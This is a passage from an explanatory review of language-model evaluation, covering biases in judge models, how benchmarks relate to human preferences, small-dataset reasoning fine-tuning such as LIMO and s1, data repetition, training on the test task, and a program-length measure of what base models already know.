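Good formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for markdown isn't necessarily a bias. To check this, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. With only 30 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the judge at 73% may not differ from people, but the judges near 97% clearly do.

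Norman and colleagues got a very different result for length. They tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, on MT-Bench answers, and the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The two studies conflict even for the same models. Llama 3.3 70B has one of the smallest correlations in Norman's test, 0.001, but the strongest preference for padding in Soumik's.

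The difference probably comes from the method. Soumik added words without changing the content, so a judge had little except length to go on. The MT-Bench answers came from different models and varied in quality, so a judge could choose on quality instead. The near-zero correlations are still surprising, because better answers are often somewhat longer, and even a fair judge would then choose longer ones more often. Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions and warn against concluding that length bias has disappeared. Their result suggests that length rarely decides between ordinary answers, though Soumik's suggests that padding can still sway a judge when answers are otherwise equal.

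The order in which a judge model sees two answers can also affect its verdict. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no preference for either position, while Qwen 3 8B favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts. Qwen was also one of the most consistent judges when asked the same question again, so detecting this bias means showing each pair in both orders, not just repeating the comparison.

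Soumik combined that remedy with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, to 71.0%. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

Judge models have improved most since 2024 at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o agreed with the correctness label 66.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 81.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%. On MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences, all three agreed with the label 83% to 85% of the time. Someone who chose a judge by its agreement with human preferences could therefore easily pick one that disagrees with a third of JudgeBench's correctness labels.

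Better judges don't necessarily have fewer biases. Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested 18 judges for twelve biases. They counted only comparisons that a judge had got right before they added an irrelevant feature, such as an invented authority, a confident tone or attractive formatting. They found significant biases, which varied a lot between judges. Training judges on examples with such features reduced the biases and largely preserved the judges' accuracy.

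### Agreement across models and disagreement between tunings

The strongest evidence that benchmarks and human preferences agree comes from a Meta study, *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested four Llama 2 Chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 160 benchmarks. They also paid 2,104 people to compare the models' responses with GPT-3.5's on more than 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. At least three people rated each pair on a seven-point scale.

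Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. Some of the highest correlations were for parts of MMLU, which participants in the LIMA debate had treated as irrelevant to alignment. But on safety prompts and prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, human ratings mostly fell as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for help with language and for open questions were unrelated to most benchmarks.

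The human data are extensive, but each correlation rests on only four points, one for each model. Any two scores that both improve with model size will correlate strongly across four sizes. With four points, even a correlation of 0.94 is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models. The predictions were close, but the researchers caution that so few models may not support general conclusions.

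Feuer and colleagues found weaker agreement between preference tests and capability benchmarks across eight leading models of 2024. Two collections of capability benchmarks, LiveBench and HELM, correlated at 0.94 with each other. LiveBench correlated at 0.65 with Chatbot Arena and 0.51 with Arena-Hard, and HELM at 0.68 and 0.40. With only eight models, an observed correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

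Both results make sense if a preference score depends on ability and style, while a benchmark score depends mainly on ability. As a simplified model, let the benchmark score be a and the preference score a + t, where a is ability and t is the effect of style. If a and t vary independently between models, with standard deviations σₐ and σₜ, the correlation between the two scores is

r = σₐ/√(σₐ² + σₜ²).

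Suppose style moves preference scores by 3 points. Among models of very different sizes, ability might move them by 10 points, which gives a correlation of 0.96 between preference scores and ability. Among several tunings of one base model, ability might move them by only 1 point, and the correlation drops to 0.32. The judge hasn't changed, but the models now differ mostly in style. If the tuning that produces the most attractive style also produces more mistakes, the correlation can be negative.

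The Llama 2 Chat models are close to the first case. They were tuned in the same way and differed mainly in size, so their styles could not differ much. The eight leading models were closer in ability and came from developers with different tuning methods. UltraChat, Tulu and Magpie fit the second case, and the one the judge scored highest was the worst at following instructions.

This also limits what we can conclude from AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena. That figure comes from 38 models, ranging from early 7-billion-parameter chatbots to GPT-4 Turbo, and almost any sensible test would put most of them in roughly the right order. Researchers who study fine-tuning usually compare models that share a base, and a judge ranks those much less reliably.

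## LIMO, s1 and small datasets tested on hard mathematics

In most of the experiments so far, small datasets looked better when a person or a judge model compared answers than when a script checked them. LIMO and s1, two projects from early 2025, are exceptions. Each fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on at most 1,000 worked solutions and reported a high score on competition mathematics.

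The hardest mathematics test used for both LIMO and s1 was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. There are two exams a year, each with 15 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a script can mark it and a guess is very unlikely to be right. Both projects also used MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

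### Eight hundred worked solutions

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied LIMA's idea to reasoning. The researchers started with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a 7B mathematics model could solve within four attempts. They then had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, try each remaining problem 32 times, and kept the 2,125 that it solved only one to three times.

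Three reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, supplied the solutions. The researchers scored each solution with a formula that put 30% of the weight on length, 25% on tentative words such as "perhaps", 25% on connectives such as "therefore" and 20% on words such as "check". They took the best solution to each problem and kept the 800 highest-scoring problem-solution pairs. Solutions could be up to 16,384 tokens long, more than 20 times the average length of LIMA's examples.

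They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for 15 passes through the data. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on two much larger public datasets. The last row shows the average score on ten benchmarks, including the two above it.

| Accuracy | Before tuning | LIMO (800) | OpenThoughts (114,000) | NuminaMath (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 63.3% | 50.2% | 6.5% |
| MATH500 | 79.4% | 95.6% | 80.6% | 59.2% |
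| Ten benchmarks | 49.9% | 78.1% | 58.3% | 32.3% |

These figures come from the paper's July 2025 revision. The first version used 817 examples, according to the project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025).

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 1,000 examples. To control how long the model worked on each problem, software could add the word "Wait" when the model tried to finish, which made it continue and often correct a mistake. This raised the AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 problems, with no further training. A later version, s1.1, also used 1,000 examples and scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 95.4% on MATH500.

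These gains in correct answers came from about as much data as LIMA used, so the contrast between preference tests and benchmarks can't simply be that benchmarks need more examples. The examples seem to teach the model to write at length, try alternatives and check the result. This could be called a format, but unlike a bulleted list, it helps the model reach the right answer by giving it room to work out intermediate results.

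An experiment by Ye and colleagues supports this. They took 500 problems that each had several correct solutions and used their formula to sort these solutions into five levels. Models tuned on higher-level solutions did better on AIME and MATH500. Length had the largest weight in the formula, so length may explain most of the difference.

The comparison with NuminaMath doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because NuminaMath's solutions are ordinary step-by-step ones, while LIMO's contain the long working of a reasoning model. Producing LIMO's 800 examples also required much more data. They were chosen from millions of problems, and one of the models that wrote their solutions had been trained on about 800,000 examples.

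### Scores that rest on 30 problems

On a 30-problem test, each correct answer is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points. On a single exam paper of 15 problems, each correct answer is worth 6.7 points and the margin is about 25.

Researchers often have the model answer each problem several times and average the results, which helps less than one might hope. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving problem i, and it answers each of n problems K times, the variance of the score is

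(1/n) × [Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K].

More attempts at each problem reduce only the second term. Four attempts halve the margin of error if a model has an even chance on every problem, but they don't reduce it at all if the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. In that case, all the uncertainty comes from which problems the examiners set.

The two versions of s1 show how unstable such scores can be. On the first AIME paper of 2025, the original solved 4 problems (26.7%) and s1.1 solved 9 (60.0%), but the margin of error on the difference is about as large as the difference itself. The two versions scored the same on AIME 2024.

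LIMO's 47-point gain on AIME 2024 is far too large to be luck, and its 16-point gain on MATH500 confirms this. The evidence for a plateau is much weaker. Ye and colleagues ranked their 2,125 problems by solution quality and trained on the top 400, the top 800 and so on.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| 400 | 57.5% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% |
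| 1,200 | 64.2% | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 69.6% | 95.8% |

LIMO describes diminishing returns after 800 examples and an early plateau. MATH500 can't show much about this, since the model trained on 400 examples already leaves only 26 problems unsolved. On AIME, going from 400 to 800 examples added 5.8 points, and going from 800 to 2,000 added 6.3, or about 4.8 per doubling. The gain per doubling shrank only slightly, although the larger sets included solutions that the formula had ranked lower. But each gain is two problems or fewer, so the AIME scores are compatible with either a plateau or a steady rise.

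The first 400 examples did most of the work, and that result is secure.

### What the Qwen models had already learned

Ye and colleagues hypothesize that 800 examples can be enough for a model that has already learned the relevant mathematics in pre-training, because the examples then only have to show it how to use that knowledge. They don't claim the same for other models.

LIMO tested whether its result depended on pre-training by tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 800 examples. This model has the same architecture as the newer Qwen2.5 model, but its pre-training data contained less mathematics and code of good quality. It scored 9.2% on AIME 2024 and 65.2% on MATH500, compared with 63.3% and 95.6% for the newer model. Scores also depended on model size. After the same tuning, the 3B version of Qwen2.5 scored 2.5% on AIME and the 72B version scored 68.3%.

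This is decent evidence that the starting model matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that pre-training is the reason. Alibaba had already tuned both 32B models as assistants, and that tuning may also have differed between them. LIMO's 800 examples added to whatever mathematics Alibaba had included at that stage.

Missing knowledge seems to limit what fine-tuning can achieve. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested tuned models on their own training examples, rewritten as multiple-choice questions. Across ten datasets, about 15% of the examples remained unlearned after training converged, meaning that the model almost never picked the right option. One of the five causes the researchers identify is that the pre-trained model lacked knowledge the example relied on. This supports Ye and colleagues' condition as a requirement, but it doesn't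 show that a few examples are enough once the model has the knowledge.

The Qwen models may already have been trained on the test problems, which would make the results less impressive. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, after MATH had been public since 2021 and the AIME 2024 problems since early 2024. Ye and colleagues removed problems that overlapped with the benchmarks from their tuning data, but they couldn't remove them from the pre-training data.

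The first version of LIMO scored 44.6% on AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5 came out. Ye and colleagues also added the 2024 Chinese high school mathematics league to reduce the risk of leaked problems, and tuning raised the score on it from 27.3% to 84.2%. Memorised answers therefore can't explain most of the improvement, although they may have inflated the scores on the older tests.

Scores from a later project are consistent with some inflation. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) lists nine models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and eight of them scored lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, often by more than 13 points. The 2025 problems may just have been harder for these models, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

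### Scaling to 1.2 million examples

Guha and colleagues took the opposite approach to LIMO and s1 and studied how far reasoning data could scale. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mostly with 31,600 examples each, to choose the best questions, filters and teacher model. They then used the best choices to build a dataset of 850,000 mathematics, 250,000 code and 100,000 science examples.

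Scores kept rising as the dataset grew from 316 to 31,600 examples. Each improvement to the recipe raised scores at every dataset size. The trend was clearer for mathematics and code than for science.

The gains continued beyond that range. The untuned model averaged 46.3% across AIME 2024, MATH500 and the easier AMC 2023 contest. Tuning on 31,600 mathematics examples raised this to 71.6%, and tuning on the full 1.2 million examples raised it to 84.2%. The last step multiplied the data by 38 and added 12.6 points, or roughly 2.5 points per doubling.

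Gains that small are easy to miss. In one of their comparisons, which used a different teacher model, the average score was 64.8% with 31,600 mathematics examples and 65.6% with 63,200. The difference of 0.8 points is smaller than the standard error of each average, which was 0.9 points.

Scores rose similarly across the project's successive public datasets. The table gives the scores of the 7B model tuned on each. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

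| Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% |

The questions and teacher models changed along with the dataset size, so these results don't isolate the effect of size. In the last step, the dataset grew by only 20% but the AIME 2025 score rose by 14.6 points, so better data must account for most of that gain.

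The second row also casts doubt on LIMO's comparison with larger datasets. The 7B model tuned on the 114,000 OpenThoughts examples scored 44.1% on GPQA Diamond. When Ye and colleagues tuned a 32B model on the same dataset, its GPQA score fell from 48.0% to 42.9%. Its score on primary school mathematics also fell, from 56.7% to 39.0%, though it solved half of the AIME problems. Something in the training or scoring probably didn't suit that dataset.

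A fairer comparison for LIMO at 32B may be DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on about 800,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues list its scores as 72.6% on AIME 2024 and 94.3% on MATH500. With a thousandth of the data, LIMO scored 63.3% and 95.6%, which put it under three problems behind on AIME. But when Guha and colleagues tuned the same 7B model on the LIMO and s1.1 datasets and on their own, their own did better. The benefit of more data seems to shrink as the starting model gets stronger, which both Dong and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues had found with school word problems.

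Guha and colleagues also got better results from hard questions and from questions that prompted long responses. But checking the teachers' answers for correctness did not significantly improve results, and variety helped less than LIMA would suggest. Code questions from the two best sources gave an overall average of 41.3%, compared with 36.4% for a mixture of 16 sources.

They also found that the number of distinct questions mattered little. In their science experiments, 31,600 examples with one answer per question gave an average of 35.0%. The same number of examples built from only about 2,000 questions, with 16 different answers each, gave 36.2%. The final dataset uses 16 answers per question, so its 1.2 million examples cover about 75,000 questions.

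### Repeating examples instead of adding new ones

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* went further and repeated whole examples, including the answers. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written working that precedes an answer.) The researchers kept the total number of weight updates constant and varied the number of different examples used.

They used three true base models: Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The training data were long solutions in mathematics, code and other subjects, each at most 10,000 tokens. Training sets ranged from 200 examples to 51,200, with each smaller set contained in the next larger one. Every update used a single example, so 51,200 updates could mean one pass through 51,200 examples or 16 passes through 3,200. Each run started from the base model and had its own learning-rate schedule. The researchers used the learning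 rate that worked best for a single pass through the largest set, a choice that, if anything, favoured new data over repetition.

The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. The models answered each AIME problem 16 times and each GPQA question 4 times, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer.

| 51,200 updates spent on | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, 51,200 examples once | 17.7% | 22.3% | 11.5% |
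| Olmo3-7B, 12,800 examples 4 times | 33.3% | 29.2% | 20.2% |
| Olmo3-7B, 3,200 examples 16 times | 42.3% | 39.2% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, 51,200 examples once | 12.3% | 11.2% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, 12,800 examples 4 times | 20.6% | 20.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, 3,200 examples 16 times | 30.6% | 31.2% | 51.0% |

Repetition gave better results in every comparison. With only 30 problems, any single AIME difference would be unreliable, but the same order on three tests and two models is hard to attribute to chance. Qwen3-4B also did much better with repetition.

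The models stopped improving once they had memorised their training data. The two larger models predicted about 98% of the training tokens correctly after 16 passes, and all of them after 32. Olmo3-7B's average over the three tests reached 38.5% at 16 passes and stayed between 38% and 39% up to 128 passes through 400 examples. Qwen3-8B peaked at 37.6% after 16 passes and fell to 30.4% after 128. The smallest model memorised faster, peaked at 29.1% after 8 passes and ended at 12.4%. The researchers suggest adding passes until accuracy on the training tokens stops rising.

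These models' predictions of held-out solutions got worse while their test scores improved, which is usually a sign of overfitting. Something similar had happened with LIMA. Repeating 200 examples also lowered MMLU scores less than training on new ones for the same number of updates.

### Learning to finish an answer

Olmo3-7B's GPQA score in the table after a single pass is very odd. It is 11.5%, while guessing would score 25% because each question has four options.

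The model scored lower after one pass because it usually failed to finish its answers. A breakdown of its GPQA answers (whose overall scores are slightly higher than those in the main results) shows that only 31% ended within the 30,000-token limit after one pass, compared with 99% after 16 passes through fewer examples. Of the answers that did end, 43.0% were correct after one pass and 40.6% after 16. By this measure, repetition taught the model to finish its answers but didn't make it better at science questions.

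The two percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because the model trained for one pass may have finished mainly the easier questions. The model trained for 16 passes completed 537 more answers and got 212 more right, equal to 39% of the additional answers, so the comparison could hide a small gain in ability. Most of the improvement on GPQA still came from finishing more answers. This breakdown covers only Olmo3-7B on GPQA, so the AIME gains could include more improvement in reasoning.

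Stopping at the right point is clearly a matter of format, and here it roughly tripled a score on a capability benchmark.

The correctness of the solutions mattered less than one would expect. The researchers grouped solutions written by Qwen3-8B by whether the final answer was right, and tuned Olmo3-7B on each group. After 16 passes through 400 examples, the model tuned on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4% for the model tuned on correct ones. The wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, which might have compensated for their errors. Even so, a model seems unlikely to learn much new mathematics from 400 solutions that all reach the wrong answer.

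### Separating examples from updates

A further experiment shows the problem with plotting scores against dataset size alone. The researchers tuned Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions from Qwen3-8B for either 6,400 or 25,600 updates. The table gives average accuracy on the three tests, with the number of passes in brackets.

| Different examples | 6,400 updates | 25,600 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 26.1% (16) | – |
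| 800 | 25.4% (8) | 30.1% (32) |
| 1,600 | 22.1% (4) | 35.5% (16) |
| 3,200 | 17.3% (2) | 33.3% (8) |
| 6,400 | 10.6% (1) | 24.1% (4) |
| 25,600 | – | 13.3% (1) |

For the same model and collection of solutions, the effect of adding examples depends on whether the number of updates or the number of passes is held fixed. With 6,400 updates, accuracy falls steadily as examples are added, from 26.1% with 400 to 10.6% with 6,400. With 25,600 updates, it peaks at 1,600 examples. With 16 passes, accuracy rises from 26.1% with 400 examples to 35.5% with 1,600, so someone who always made 16 passes might conclude that the model needed more data. Accuracy also rises with one pass, but at a much lower level.

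New examples still help. At 16 passes, the larger set did better, and the best result with 25,600 updates beat the best with 6,400. The benefit depends on the quality of the teacher. When a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the solutions, going from 400 examples to 1,600 at 16 passes only raised accuracy from 20.6% to 20.8%.

In LIMO's size experiment, too, the extra AIME points could come from the new problems or from the longer training. Ye and colleagues always made 15 passes over the data in batches of 64, so training took about 94 updates with 400 examples and 470 with 2,000. The power-law study by Raghavendra and colleagues also let the number of updates grow with the data.

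Even with the number of updates held fixed, the benefit of more data depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues tested this with short solutions to school word problems and found that more distinct examples helped. With long solutions, a single pass may leave the model unable to finish its answers, in which case the extra variety doesn't help. To measure what more data adds, researchers therefore need to vary the number of examples and the number of passes independently, tune the learning rate for each combination, and report how many answers the model completed.

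## How much of a benchmark gain the base model could already deliver

A rise in a benchmark score after fine-tuning can combine three gains. The tuned model may give its answers in a better form, writing out its working, putting the answer where the scoring script reads it, and then stopping. Practice may also help, since a model trained on thousands of school word problems may choose the right operation more reliably, even if it could already carry out every step. Any remaining gain is new ability, which the base model could not have shown under any prompt.

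Only the gain in ability would clearly refute the superficial alignment hypothesis, and nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can try every prompt. Few-shot testing does put a limit on it, though. Suppose the base model scores z with no solved examples in the prompt and f with the best examples anyone has tried, and the tuned model scores t. The gain splits into

t − z = (f − z) + (t − f).

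The base model could already deliver f − z, because prompting changes no weights. New ability can account for at most t − f, and a better prompt would raise f and lower this limit further. (The limit applies to the net gain, since tuning could add ability on some questions and spoil the answers to others.)

Whether fine-tuning appears to add new ability can depend on the baseline. On Natural Questions, five examples in the prompt raised LLaMA 13B's score slightly more than training on 6,000 similar questions did, so the gain from training can be explained without any new ability.

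### Llama 3 8B with and without solved examples

The power-law study tested every model zero-shot, which isolates the effect of training but gives the untuned model no hint about the form of the answer. Raghavendra and colleagues plot the untuned Llama-3-8B's zero-shot score on GSM8K without printing the value. The closest score they print is 14.7%, for the copy tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples. That copy had learned to respond to requests but had no special training in mathematics.

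Meta's own tests of the untuned model gave far higher scores. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a few-shot score of 57.2%, plus or minus 2.7 points. A separate test with 16 solved examples in the prompt gave 60.0%, plus or minus 9.6, a margin that implies the test had only about 100 problems. The last two columns of the table show the gain that remains over each baseline. The 46.5% score was measured, and the 62.4% score comes from the fitted power law.

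| Baseline | Score | After 1,000 GSM8K examples (46.5%) | After about 7,500 (62.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on LIMA, zero-shot | 14.7% | +31.8 | +47.7 |
| Untuned, few-shot | 57.2% | −10.7 | +5.2 |
| Untuned, 16 solved examples | 60.0% | −13.5 | +2.4 |

Training on the full GSM8K set adds almost 48 points over the first baseline and about 5 over the second. The model tuned on 1,000 examples scored lower than the untuned model with a few examples in its prompt. According to the fitted curve, tuning needs about 3,800 examples to reach 57.2%, or about 4,200 with the other set of constants Raghavendra and colleagues give.

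These subtractions are rough because the two teams tested the model differently. Raghavendra and colleagues used a chat template and a system message describing the model as an expert in mathematics. Their sampling settings may also have lowered the tuned models' scores. Meta lists its number of solved examples and other settings in an online repository. A fair comparison would use the same solved examples and sampling settings for the tuned and untuned models.

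The models also differed slightly. Meta's paper describes Llama 3.1, while Raghavendra and colleagues used the original Llama 3. This difference probably explains little of the gap. *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) tested both models on school word problems in eleven languages, with three solved examples in the prompt. Llama 3 averaged 27.5% and Llama 3.1 averaged 28.4%, with a lead of at most 4.4 points in any language.

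Memorised test problems could also have inflated the few-shot score. Meta estimated that 41% of GSM8K's test problems overlapped with its pre-training text, but that the overlap added 0.0 points to the 8B model's score. Meta acknowledges that methods for detecting such overlap are imperfect, but its estimate is some evidence that the 57.2% reflects problem solving.

On this benchmark, then, the untuned model could probably deliver most of what looked like a large gain from tuning. Form should matter less on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, because each task supplies the start of a Python function, which a base model can simply continue. Meta's untuned 8B model scored 37.2%, and the version after Meta's full post-training (all the training that follows pre-training) scored 72.6%. The margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, which leaves a gain of at least 25 points that form can't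 easily explain.

Meta's training was far larger than small-data tuning. It included supervised fine-tuning on more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, along with other methods. In the power-law study, the fitted curve puts Llama-3-8B at only 40.2% on HumanEval+ after training on 10,000 exercises. HumanEval+ is somewhat stricter than HumanEval, and its extra tests lowered the score of Meta's post-trained model by 5.5 points. Even allowing for that, the 10,000 exercises seem to have added little to the base model's score, while Meta's training nearly doubled it. The scores alone don't show whether the larger gain came from practice on short Python tasks or from new ability.

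### The same practice for every model

A few solved examples show a model the expected form of an answer but give it very little practice. Base models also differ in how much practice they have had before fine-tuning. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies how much these differences affect comparisons between models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training. They distinguish it from leaking the test questions and don't regard it as cheating. For example, some developers mix question-and-answer data into pre-training. Others choose their pre-training text by checking which mixture gives the best benchmark scores, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say Llama 3's developers did.

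They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later. To allow for differences in the amount of pre-training, they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute and r is the accuracy of guessing. The constant c marks the amount of compute at which models start to beat guessing, and α measures how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute.

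They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and repeated the comparison. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points. In the rows marked "options listed", the prompt shows the possible answers, as MMLU normally does. In the others, a script checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

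| Test | Gap as released | Gap after the same practice |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, options listed | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC, options listed | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, options listed | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, options not listed | 0.8 | – |
| ARC, options not listed | 0.1 | – |
| HellaSwag, options not listed | 1.2 | – |

None of the gaps after practice was statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the practice, and some of them started at chance level and improved by double digits.

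The large gap on GSM8K appeared even though every prompt contained five solved examples. Few-shot testing shows every model the same format, but it therefore doesn't remove the advantage of having trained more on that format.

In the rows without listed options, newer models did no better than older ones, so they probably knew no more for the same compute. This suggests that practice for MMLU had made them better at answering multiple-choice questions. Training on the questions collected as practice for MMLU also removed the gap on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, so the kind of task apparently mattered rather than the subject.

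Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this by recreating the gap using only older models. They fine-tuned copies of these models on the practice data, and the copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models had led older ones. They then gave both groups the same further practice, and the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Practice also changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5, whose developers included instruction data in pre-training, looked clearly better than Llama 2 for its compute. Pythia, a family trained on a curated collection with little such data, scored no better than chance at any size. After practice, all three families followed much the same trend. Differences in practice may also explain some of Llama-3-8B's large lead over Llama-2-7B in the power-law study. Llama-3-8B had more than eight times as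 much pre-training compute, and perhaps more practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, with equal practice, it closely matched Llama 2 70B, which had used a similar amount of compute.

The results are good evidence that practice accounts for most of the newer models' advantage, but they don't rule out some real progress. In a further analysis, the part of the GSM8K gap that practice did not explain was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a true advantage of up to about 6 points is possible.

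It is also debatable whether training on 600,000 mathematics problems should count as practice. If a model scores near zero with five examples in its prompt but solves many problems after that much training, it may have already had the ability and needed a lot of repetition to use it reliably, or the training may have taught it arithmetic procedures. In the experiment, models with equal compute ended up at about the same level, which is compatible with both explanations.

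Weak models needed tens of thousands of practice examples to get the full benefit, even in a seemingly simple format like multiple choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much pre-training compute the older models needed before they began to beat guessing on MMLU. The estimate fell from 1.3 × 10²² operations with no practice to 5.6 × 10²¹ after 6,400 practice questions, 1.1 × 10²¹ after 16,000 and 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000.

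The gain from a small fine-tuning dataset therefore depends on the base model's pre-training. A thousand word problems could look very effective on a model from early 2023 and almost useless on one whose pre-training already included many worked solutions. This may be another reason Harada and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using more than 1,000 examples, since most of their base models were newer.

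Fine-tuning can also lower a well-practised model's score. Training Llama 3 8B on the practice data at the usual learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ made it less accurate, so the researchers had to lower the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Raghavendra and colleagues trained the same model at 1 × 10⁻⁵, five times the rate that worked. They used smaller batches and different data, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but poor training settings could be part of why fine-tuning on 1,000 examples did worse than putting a few in the prompt.

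Equal practice is hard to arrange. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that it takes considerable fine-tuning and that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that on reasoning tasks, the same base model can score very differently depending on the practice dataset, so a comparison may reflect the dataset more than the models. The paper proposes practice through reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves, which needs no separate training set.

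### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how much information someone has to add to a base model to reach a given score, which avoids having to separate form, practice and ability. If a few hundred bytes are enough to turn a model that fails at school mathematics into one that succeeds, the base model must already have had the mathematical ability.

They define a task T by its possible inputs, how likely each input is, and a rule that scores the answers. A program P has access to the model's weights θ, and its score is the average it would get over all inputs. The complexity of reaching a target score δ, given the model, is the length in bits of the shortest program that gets there:

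C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }.

This measure adapts Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a particular string, to tasks that have many inputs and don't require perfect answers. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can use a pre-trained model.

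No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote many programs of three kinds and recorded the length and score of each:

- Some contain compressed training data. The program unpacks a batch of examples, updates the model on it, unpacks the next batch, and finally answers the test questions with the tuned model.
- Others contain adapter weights, a small set of extra numbers that modify the model's layers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the smallest such adapter has 8,192 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the layer itself.
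- The rest contain a compressed prompt with solved examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and leave the weights alone.

The compression uses the model's own predictions. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 50% takes one bit and a token with probability one in a thousand takes about ten. The total for an example is the loss that fine-tuning minimises, measured in bits. Text that the model already predicts well therefore takes few bits. For GSM8K, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used MetaMath, an existing dataset that extends the GSM8K training set to 395,000 examples. It compressed to about 30 million bits, or roughly 76 bits per example.

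Measuring program length puts the arguments based on small datasets (such as those of LIMO and s1), small adapters and good prompts on a single scale. In these experiments, prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training data among those of medium length and adapters among the longest. A few-shot score is then one point on the curve of score against program length, at the very short end.

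### Results in bits

The experiments used three models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion. With an empty prompt, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, less than a short paragraph of plain text) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%, a gain of at least 42 points.

Most of those bits are ordinary code. The Python script that runs the untuned model with an empty prompt already takes 2,952 bits, so the improvement took only about 1,400 more, or 176 bytes. It's hard to see how a method for solving word problems could fit into 176 bytes, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed to solve them. This is probably the clearest evidence for the hypothesis from any capability benchmark.

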